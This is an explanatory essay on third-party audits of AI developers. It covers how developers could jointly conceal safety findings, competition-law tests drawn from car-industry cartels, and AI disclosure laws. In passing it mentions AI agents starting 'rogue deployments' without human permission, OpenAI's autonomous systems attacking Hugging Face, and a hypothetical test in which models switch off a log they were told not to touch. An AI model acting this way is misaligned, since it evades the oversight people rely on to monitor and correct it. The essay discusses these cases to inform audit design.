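# Third-party audits of AI developers and the exposure of coordinated concealment

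## What AI audits are and what developers can hide

An AI audit checks whether an AI company's claims about its models and conduct are true and meet a stated standard. Auditors do this for people who cannot check for themselves. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta hold most of the evidence about how safe their models are, while customers, insurers, lawmakers and the public see what the companies choose to publish and what outsiders can learn by using the finished product.

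A developer is a company that trains and releases AI models. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working attack code or lies about having finished a task. An audit is broader, though it may draw on evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's records, technology, activities and claims. A developer can fail an audit even if its model passes every evaluation, for instance because staff tested an older version than the one on sale. It can also fail because managers read a bad result and released the model anyway.

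An audit gives outsiders assurance, meaning grounds for believing its conclusion. The assurance level is how much confidence the conclusion deserves, and it depends on the auditor's access, time and methods. People tend to overestimate it. Accountants speak of an "expectations gap" because the public takes a clean audit as proof that there was no fraud, which auditors have never promised.

### Who does the checking

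Some checks are internal. In 2015, reviewers inside Amazon stopped the company from deploying a résumé-screening system that discriminated. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) cites this case in favour of internal reviews. Internal reviewers work closely with the system, can question the people who built it, and pose little threat to trade secrets. But they answer to the company, which can choose the standard and publish only the flattering results. AI developers routinely rely on such teams. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a two-stage process in which internal staff first assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then the safeguards against them. Outsiders may supplement this work.

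In a contracted check, an outside body works under terms agreed with the developer. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published account, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

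Fully independent auditors owe nothing to the company they study and don't need its permission, but the company can still cut off their access. Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory studied whether Facebook's ad delivery system amplified political misinformation. In August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, saying their data collection broke its terms of service.

In these three cases freedom rises as access falls. A third-party audit, meaning a check by an outside body with access to non-public information, tries to get both, and where no law compels access it usually has to start from a contract. (Farley and Lansang use "third-party" differently, for uninvited researchers like those at New York University, and call hired outsiders "external".)

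### What a developer knows and outsiders do not

Developers can give auditors material that they withhold from the public. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic provided three things that ordinary readers did not have: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal critique of the report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The material that matters most to an auditor falls into six categories.

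- Training data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' openness, companies were most opaque about their training data, their training compute, and the use and impact of their main models after release. The data bear directly on safety claims: a model that met the test questions during training can score well from memory, and nobody without the data can rule that out.
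- Computing use: how much processing power went into each training run, and how the company divides the rest. These records can also expose a run that nobody mentioned. Brundage and colleagues call this the "completeness problem", the difficulty of confirming that a developer has left nothing important out.
- Unreleased models that staff already use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not highly robust ones. Testing the public products alone could not have settled that.
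- Failed tests. Published results rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or reveal whether the company softened or dropped a bad finding. Some failures also happen during training and leave no trace in the finished model. Alexander Meinke of the evaluation group Apollo Research, whose remarks to TechCrunch appear in Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, wants every developer to be able to say whether a model ever tried to undermine its own safety training. At present, Meinke argues, the public has to trust companies both to look and to report truthfully.
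- Incidents. An attack on somebody else tends to come out, as when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A near miss on the developer's own servers has no outside victim to report it, and yet near misses are often the early warning, as aviation safety engineers have learned.
- Safety decisions: who approved a release, on what evidence, and over whose objection. Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so as to meet a launch date. Decisions also turn on thresholds that leave room for judgement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers, who had read a private version, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early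 warning threshold.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Much of this should not be published. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information: some would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is easy to accept when developers withhold analyses of how someone might use a model to build a chemical or biological weapon. Privacy is another reason, because training data and incident records can contain the conversations, medical details or passwords of people who never agreed to publication.

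Each of these grounds justifies withholding information from particular people: trade secrets from competitors, weaknesses in safeguards from attackers, and users' conversations from anyone who has no business reading them. An auditor bound to confidentiality belongs to none of these groups. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as showing the most sensitive files to a few members of the audit team on the company's premises. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, which justifies using small teams and locked rooms but is a poor reason to have no auditor.

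A developer can also disclose that a model failed a safety test without revealing how to reproduce the failure. For example, it can publish the result while withholding the prompts that drew dangerous chemistry out of the model. Security flaws that the developer has not yet fixed are harder to handle, because even disclosing that a flaw exists may help an attacker. This is a good reason to delay disclosure until the flaw is fixed.

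Other motives for concealment protect only the company. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the algorithm-auditing firm ORCAA, has described lawyers who turn the firm away because an audit that found an unfixable problem would take away their client's "plausible deniability". Farley and Lansang cite this as a danger with both internal reviewers and hired auditors. It is in a way worse than hiding a result, because the company makes sure there is never a result to hide. Another such motive is avoiding embarrassment. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Under the proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. That is the right rule on paper, but the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, quoted in Krywko's *Can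 independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, doubts that it will hold. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

The redactions in METR's study of research at Anthropic show how hard it is for outsiders to tell legitimate confidentiality from concealment. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a trade-secret reason and arguably a safety reason, since faster rivals may mean a faster race. The public cannot test this explanation. But METR had seen the redacted material and could warn readers how much of the argument rested on it. This gives the public only weak evidence, but they would have none if no outsider had seen the material.

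### One missing test, three explanations

Suppose four developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, each run the same evaluation before releasing a new model. The model gets a long task on a simulated company network and an instruction never to touch the log that records its actions. All four models switch off the log in some runs, and the companies then publish safety reports that omit the test.

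A week before launch, a manager at Alder strikes out the paragraph about the log, and the report goes out with the claim that the model respects its operators' restrictions. This is unilateral concealment, in which one developer decides for itself to withhold information that outsiders need to judge its claims. It would be concealment whatever the other three developers did.

The other developers also leave out the test. Birch's lawyers fear that a customer will quote the failure in court. Cedar's researchers sincerely think the test is badly designed. Dogwood's managers see that none of the three published reports mentions the test and decide not to be the only company with bad news. This is parallel silence, in which developers withhold the same kind of information, each for its own reasons and without an agreement. Dogwood's silence still counts because it followed its rivals' example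 without making an agreement with them.

The third version differs in one fact. A month before the first launch, the four heads of safety met at an industry workshop and agreed that none of them would report the test until all of them did. This is coordinated opacity, in which two or more developers withhold the same kind of information under an agreement or shared understanding, written or not. With that understanding, each company no longer has to worry that a candid competitor will make its omission obvious.

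The published reports are identical in the second and third versions, so an outsider cannot tell which version is true by reading them more closely. The companies and their pact are invented, and a shared gap in real developers' reports is not enough reason to suspect them of such a pact. A more ordinary explanation is possible. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the Transparency Index scored landed in the middle of the ranking, and the index suggests that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little to gain from a high one. This is a conjecture from scores, made without seeing any company's internal files, but it describes how companies could come to withhold the same information without ever discussing it.

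### How auditing reached AI

AI audits are modelled on the audit of company accounts, in which an outsider reads confidential books and publishes an opinion that investors can use. Brundage and colleagues see the audit failures at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to inspect and discipline audit firms.

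Academics brought a rougher form of auditing to software. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues described ways for outsiders to test an online platform for discrimination, including "scraping", the automated collection of what a site displays, and "sock puppets", fake accounts that pose as different kinds of user. The work carried legal risk because companies invoked the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from 1984, against researchers who broke a site's terms of service. Court rulings in 2020 and 2021 narrowed the law but did not settle when a written policy can make access illegal. Meanwhile a small industry of hired auditors grew up, and critics began to complain of "audit washing", the use of a narrow or selectively published audit to deflect criticism. HireVue, which sells hiring software, drew that kind of criticism when it released only some findings from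 an already limited audit.

For large language models, the usual check became a test by outsiders, whom developers invited to probe a finished model, typically shortly before release. Government testers in Britain and the United States found problems that developers fixed before release. But Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Participation was voluntary, the contracts were confidential, and developers' published descriptions of their models sometimes did not name the evaluators.

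In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, launched an institute to promote outside audits. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that AI companies "kind of write their own rules." METR's pilot with four developers that spring went deeper than earlier exercises, and METR was open about the concessions this required. Any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public hearing of it, and METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies.

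The calls grew louder after the attack on Hugging Face. In September Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each promised embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access approaching an employee's. Anthropic and other companies also pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators under a voluntary White House accord. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. By October, California and dozens of countries wanted to make AI audits mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). OpenAI named its first four assessor organisations in November, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*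 (2026) said the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. The assessors could not, for example, read OpenAI's internal messages, where a decision like Alder's would most likely leave a trace.

An audit system that could uncover such a decision, and tell it from a pact among four companies, takes the following steps, in order:

1. Work out whether a silence that several developers share points to an agreement or to separate decisions.
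2. Set enforceable duties on what developers must disclose, when, and to whom.
3. Record models, their versions and parent models, and their training data in a public provenance registry.
4. Choose the scope and assurance level of each audit.
5. Check whether the evidence a developer hands over is true and complete.
6. Secure the auditor's independence and right to publish.
7. Decide who selects the auditor and who pays.
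8. Set up an oversight body to license, inspect and discipline auditors.
9. Penalise concealment, and offer leniency or protection to those who report it.

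## Telling coordinated silence from separate decisions to keep quiet

When Birch, Cedar and Dogwood all leave the same failed test out of their safety reports, the reports look alike whether or not the companies agreed to omit it. To find out whether they agreed, an investigator needs some idea of what each company would have published if it had decided alone, and evidence that something besides its own interests kept it from disclosing the failure.

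### Why companies deciding alone should disclose

Economic theory predicts that companies deciding alone will disclose almost everything. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both presented versions of this argument in 1981. Economists call the process "unravelling" because the companies with the best news disclose first, and those with the next-best news then disclose so that they aren't mistaken for companies with worse news.

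In a simple example, five developers have models with safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free, but cannot fake it. Buyers value safer models more, and they know the five scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, buyers treat every model as average, which is 60. The top developer's model scores 40 points higher than buyers assume, so that developer publishes. This lowers the average of the silent group to 50, and now the developer with 80 has a strong reason to publish too.

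| Scores still unpublished | What buyers assume about each | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 100, gaining 40 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 80, gaining 30 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60, gaining 20 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40, gaining 10 |
| 20 | 20 | nobody; buyers already know |

The developer with 60 would have been content to stay silent if the better developers had too. It publishes only because they have published and buyers now group it with the worse ones. The developer with 20 never has to publish, since buyers can infer its number from its silence.

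Real AI developers don't behave like this. The argument depends on several assumptions, and some silence can persist if any one of them fails.

Publishing may harm a developer, because customers can quote what it publishes in court or rivals can copy it. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 25 points. The developers with 100 and 80 still gain 15 and 5 points overall by publishing. The developer with 60 would gain only 20 before subtracting the 25, so it keeps quiet along with the two below it, and buyers assume 40 for all three.

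Some buyers may also read the published scores but draw no conclusion from a missing one. Suppose half of them do this and go on assuming 60. Once the top three developers have published, these buyers value a model without a published score at 60 and the rest value it at 30. The average is 45, so the developer with 40 is better off not publishing.

A third possibility is that buyers can't tell whether a developer has anything to hide. Suppose they judge each developer separately and think there is an even chance that it never ran the test. A silent developer may be untested, with an expected score of 60, or it may have tested and scored 20 or 40. The first case has a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2 (half of two fifths), so the buyers' best guess is (0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 30) ÷ 0.7, or about 51. A developer that knows it scored 40 can stay silent and be rated higher, because buyers can't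 distinguish it from developers that never ran the test. The "plausible deniability" that O'Neil's would-be clients wanted is so valuable for this reason.

Finally, the developers may agree to keep quiet. If all five do, buyers assume that each one scores 60. Compared with full disclosure, the worst developer gains 40 points and the best loses 40. The pact therefore hurts the best developers unless it brings them another benefit, such as relief from an expensive race to improve or a smaller risk of stricter regulation.

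Three of these four explanations involve no agreement, so a shared silence is weak evidence of coordination. But publishing costs and inattentive buyers explain the silence of mediocre developers much better than that of excellent ones. If a developer has a flattering result and could publish it cheaply but doesn't, its silence needs another explanation. Outsiders usually can't spot such a case because they don't know the result, but an auditor with access to internal test records can.

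### How competition law finds an agreement

Competition lawyers have spent decades trying to distinguish coordination from independent decisions, mostly in cases about prices. Two petrol stations that charge the same price may have agreed on it, or each may have seen the other's price and matched it independently. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a plaintiff must show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that alleging parallel conduct and merely asserting a conspiracy is not enough for a case to proceed. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position in *Wood Pulp* (1993), holding that parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is the only plausible explanation.

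The agreement can be very informal. *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority against a group of carmakers, defines an agreement as any "concurrence of wills" between companies, in whatever form. The law also covers concerted practices, in which companies stop short of an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Each company has to decide its policy independently. Dogwood may read its rivals' reports and follow their example, but the companies' heads of safety may not agree on a policy at a workshop.

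An investigator doesn't need a signed document to prove an agreement. The CMA applies the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, and cites a tribunal ruling that a single piece of evidence, or a wholly circumstantial case, can be enough in the right context. If the purpose of an agreement is by its nature harmful to competition, the CMA doesn't have to prove any effect on customers. Restrictions on advertising can qualify. A pact to leave out a safety test might well qualify too, if customers care about safety when they choose a model, though this argument relies on an analogy with cars.

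Several kinds of evidence can turn a suspicious silence into a case.

- Communications between the companies are the strongest. Contact alone shows only that they had an opportunity, and people who work on AI safety meet constantly for good reasons. What matters is whether they discussed what to publish. Attending quietly is not always a defence: in the carmakers' case the CMA noted which companies had failed to distance themselves from what others said in the room.
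- Acts against self-interest are things a company would be foolish to do unless it expected its rivals to do the same, such as withholding a good result that customers are asking for. The investigator has to rule out private reasons first. A company with an excellent score this year may fear having to publish a poor one next year.
- Sudden simultaneous changes count for more than slow convergence. If four developers with different release schedules all drop the same test in the same month, imitation is a poor explanation, because it takes time. A new law, a court ruling or the discovery of a fault in the test would be a good one.
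- Policing, in which one company complains that another has disclosed too much, is hard to explain unless both recognise a rule.

### Cars that could have been cleaner

Two European cases applied this evidence to something other than price. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen Group and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on diesel exhaust cleaning. The technology, selective catalytic reduction, injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car with a larger AdBlue tank can use more of the solution, and so remove more nitrogen oxides, before the driver has to refill it.

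Engineers from the companies met regularly to discuss the technology. The Commission found that between 25 June 2009 and 1 October 2014 they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding on average AdBlue consumption. They also exchanged commercially sensitive information. Each company could then be confident that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required. The companies had the technology to go further, but the agreement removed the competitive reason to use it.

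According to BusinessNow.mt's *Volkswagen BMW fined 1 billion by EU over emissions cartel*, which cites Reuters, the European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler had revealed the cartel and paid nothing, avoiding a fine of about €727 million. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was its first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, and by another 10% because all the companies acknowledged their part and settled.

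The decision covers less than its reputation suggests. The Commission did not decide whether the cars met emission standards, and it saw no sign that the companies had coordinated the illegal software that some carmakers used to cheat emissions tests. It dropped a second line of inquiry, about particle filters for petrol engines, for lack of evidence. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* disputes the agreement's practical importance, emphasising that BMW's tanks were well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this. That may well be true, but the Commission did not need to show that the agreement had made cars dirtier, because it treated the agreement's purpose as unlawful in itself.

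### Cars that were greener than the advertisements

The second case is much closer to the pact at the industry workshop, because the companies agreed on what not to disclose. European law required that at least 85% of a new car be recyclable and 95% recoverable, which also counts material burned for energy. It also required carmakers to publish information on the subject.

In April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 car manufacturers and their trade association, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA), about €458 million. Its press release, reprinted as Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million*, describes a cartel that ran from 29 May 2002 to 4 September 2017. Its members agreed not to pay dismantlers for processing scrapped cars, and not to promote how much of a car could be recycled, recovered or reused, or how much recycled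 material went into a new one. The Commission concluded that they wanted to stop buyers from considering recycling, because this might have pushed companies to do more than the law required. ACEA organised many of the cartel's meetings.

A sixteenth manufacturer, Mercedes-Benz, reported the cartel in September 2019 and avoided a fine of about €35 million. Volkswagen received the largest fine, €127.7 million, and ACEA was fined €500,000, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling cartel* (2025). On the same day, the CMA announced British fines totalling £77.7 million for ten manufacturers and two trade bodies, according to its *Car industry settles competition law case*.

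The CMA's full decision quotes minutes and emails at length and is worth reading for anyone who has to look for a pact of this kind. At an ACEA working group on 29 May 2002, one participant reminded the others that under "the agreed industry position" recycling was not a competitive issue, and that they must not use the published information to promote sales. The CMA found no sign that anyone present disagreed. A note from another meeting in the same period went further, recommending that a producer whose calculation came out above the legal targets redo it so that the result stayed close to them.

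The language grew more careful as drafts circulated. In September 2002 a paper urged companies to stick to the legal requirement "to avoid useless overbidding on figures for recoverability". By December that phrase was gone and the recommendation had become a set of guidelines. The CMA compared the versions and still treated the final one as evidence of an intention to coordinate. In June 2007 the companies set out their position in the "ELV (end-of-life vehicle) Charta", which committed them to avoid a "competitive race" in publishing recycling data. Three years later they decided against having ACEA formally approve it because that might cause antitrust problems.

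The minutes also show why companies with good figures went along. In November 2005 participants worried that if one manufacturer publicized excellent recyclability data, the authorities might impose stricter rates on everybody. Avoiding stricter rates is the kind of extra benefit without which the best developers in the five-developer example would not accept silence. Renault, the manufacturer with the most to gain from publicity, also behaved as we would expect from the example. It had a public target of 50 kilograms of recycled material per car by 2015, saw the subject as an area of competition, and obtained an exception that let it keep advertising recycled content.

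Renault was still supposed to keep quiet about recyclability above 85%. When a video on its website claimed 95%, competitors objected at a meeting in May 2007, and Renault's representative promised to ask for a correction. Other companies policed themselves. An importer of Mitsubishi vehicles was competing for a customer who had asked about recyclability, and it wanted a figure for the L200 pickup truck. A Mitsubishi employee warned that giving out the real maximum would make the "gentleman's agreement" meaningless. A company that hesitates to use a better number that a customer has asked for is very clearly acting against its own interest.

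Some of those involved had a respectable technical argument. A Ford employee told the CMA that recyclability figures could mislead, because in theory every car is 99–100% recyclable. A Mitsubishi employee said that higher figures reflected a different method of calculation rather than a real technical improvement. Both may have been sincere, as Cedar's researchers are about their badly designed test. But a legitimate aim does not make an agreement lawful if it also has an anticompetitive object. Any of these companies could have decided on its own that the figure was misleading and left it out.

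The record still has gaps. Emails from June 2006 show Ford and Renault arguing about whether to advertise recycled content, and the CMA could not tell whether the companies had reached an understanding on that point by then. The companies that settled in Britain admitted the infringement and gave up their right to appeal, so no tribunal tested the evidence, and the CMA made no finding about the effect on customers. But the documents do establish, about as firmly as such things can be, that large competitors kept up an agreement not to disclose for 15 years, through an ordinary trade association, while publishing everything the law required.

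### What the Transparency Index can detect

No court or competition authority is publicly known to have found a comparable agreement among AI developers to hide safety information. This offers limited reassurance, since the recycling cartel had been over for two years when Mercedes-Benz reported it. However, the best-known figures on secrecy in the industry are not evidence of such an agreement.

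Those figures come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Its researchers, from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, wrote 100 questions about what a company discloses. Thirty-four cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked companies to report on their practices, and for six of the 13 it compiled the information itself, using AI agents to search and people to check what the agents found. Companies could then discuss and clarify their results.

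Part of the fall comes from a change in the measure. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* acknowledges that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the questions. That edition also added four companies, which all scored in the bottom half. But some of the decline is real. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

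Some of the details would interest anyone investigating a conspiracy, but each has an ordinary explanation. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Anthropic and OpenAI had very similar patterns of disclosure, as did Amazon and Google. Measuring the overlap between training data and tests takes a lot of work and can only make a company's results look worse. Companies that sell similar products under the same laws will tend to get similar advice from their lawyers.

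Other results are evidence against an industry-wide pact. IBM scored 95 and answered six questions that no other company answered, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers concluded from this spread that each company's own priorities matter more than pressures common to the industry. The spread does not rule out an agreement between two or three companies about one kind of test, because the index isn't designed to detect one. It scores what companies disclose, so it usually cannot distinguish a company that has a bad result from one that never ran the test. It appears only once a year, which makes it hard to tell when changes happened, and the researchers have no access to companies' internal messages. Auditors can best use the index to decide where to start. Where several developers miss the same question, an auditor can ask each of them when it decided not to publish, who decided,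 and whom they had talked to.

### Safety cooperation under the same law

Developers also have good reasons to talk to each other about safety, so a rule that treated every such conversation as suspect would do harm. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, the legal scholar Felstead (2026) lists joint testing, warnings about incidents and near misses, shared research methods, pooled computing power, common standards and coordinated pauses in development. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025 but tested only models they had already released, and Felstead thinks fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been the reason.

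The diesel case indicates where European enforcers draw the line. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the carmakers from the head of the competition department, lists forms of cooperation that the department saw no reason to pursue. The companies could standardise the filler neck for AdBlue, and they could write minimum quality requirements for parts, since each remained free to demand more. They could also plan a supply network using anonymised and aggregated data, and prepare a common position on future legislation as long as they didn't use it to coordinate their conduct in the market. By analogy, AI developers could agree on a minimum set of safety tests that each may exceed, but an agreement to publish no more than the minimum would repeat the conduct of the recycling cartel.

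A temporary shared silence can be harmless or even necessary. If four developers discover that the same trick defeats all their safeguards, it makes sense to withhold the details until each has a fix. This fits the definition of coordinated opacity, and an auditor would judge it by exactly what the developers are withholding, when the silence ends, and whether somebody outside the group, such as a regulator, knows about it. The carmakers' agreement, by contrast, had no end date and depended on regulators not learning how much better the cars could do.

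American law is harder to predict. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering justifications, including agreements to limit output, which a coordinated pause closely resembles. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. The risk falls in between if each company signs separately with a common auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Commitments, notification,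 verification and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they are also excellent evidence of an agreement.

Citing safety may not protect a company from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

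The question reached a court in September 2026, when four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is public. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

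These are allegations about a slowdown that the executives discussed openly, not a secret agreement to hide test results. The case has two of the usual kinds of evidence for coordination, communication between rivals and strikingly close timing. It would be stronger with proof that each company had committed to something definite, or that any of them then held back a product it would otherwise have released. Three executives endorsing a rival's essay may amount to an agreement, or may only show that all four hold the same opinion and would like the government to act on it. The plaintiffs accept part of this distinction, since they don't object to a company slowing down by its own decision. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

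Amodei had anticipated the problem. The essay suggested that the government should mediate "or at least enable" discussions between the companies, and Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman held that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, thinks private agreements between profit-seeking companies are themselves a danger to safety.

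Felstead favours a narrow mechanism and opposes any general exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. A company can already ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover pauses. A 2015 law exempts companies that share information about cybersecurity threats, and Congress could copy it for AI risks. If a statute required developers to stop at certain thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because complying with the statute would not be a conspiracy.

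The wording of an exemption matters more for preventing concealment than whether one exists. An exemption for exchanging safety information could leave the public worse off if developers used it to tell each other about failures and then agreed to tell nobody else. The exemption could instead protect the exchange but exclude any agreement about what participants tell customers, regulators or auditors, and require minutes that an auditor may read. The four heads of safety could then compare notes on models that switch off their own logs and work on a fix together. Their promise not to report the test would be unprotected, and they would have to make it in a meeting whose minutes an auditor could read.

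## Writing disclosure duties that can be enforced

The four heads of safety who agree to keep quiet about a failed test break no disclosure law unless one requires them to report it. Such a law has to specify which companies must report, what they must report and to whom, the deadline and format, and what they may redact. The duty can be enforced only if someone outside the company can tell whether the company has met it.

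California, New York and the EU have each made these choices for the most advanced models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

The first text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, excerpted on Counsel Stack, forbade large developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the Act into line with California's law. The replacement text, New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, drops the ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

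Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. On 10 July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply, but Meta refused to sign it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations for the safety duties |
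| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Safety framework | Published | Published, "in detail" | Sent to the EU's AI Office; summary published if needed to manage risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient of incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and national authorities |
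| Outside evaluation | Disclose how far it was used | Disclose how far it was used | Required, with exceptions |

### Who must report, and what

Computing power is a convenient threshold because developers usually know before training whether they will cross it. But it is hard for outsiders to check, and the California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to consider that difficulty when it reviews the definitions each year. Revenue is easier to verify. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must still report incidents in both states, but the penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident faces no fine under either law.

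A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. This makes the company's own promises enforceable, but a company that promises little takes on few obligations. In California, the framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as setting danger thresholds and securing unreleased models. New York State Senate's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements* (2026) requires more, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten. After a material change to the framework, both states give the developer 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

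With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. If the frameworks of Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood list the log test as an assessment of catastrophic risk, all four companies break the law by omitting it. If the frameworks never mention the test, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood can probably leave it out. Alder faces more legal risk because it claimed that its model respects operators' restrictions, and both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management. Alder's lawyers would argue that the prohibition doesn't cover this claim because log files have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

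A drafter can avoid this argument by letting a regulator name a minimum set of tests whose results every developer must report. Otherwise each company decides which of its failures it has to disclose.

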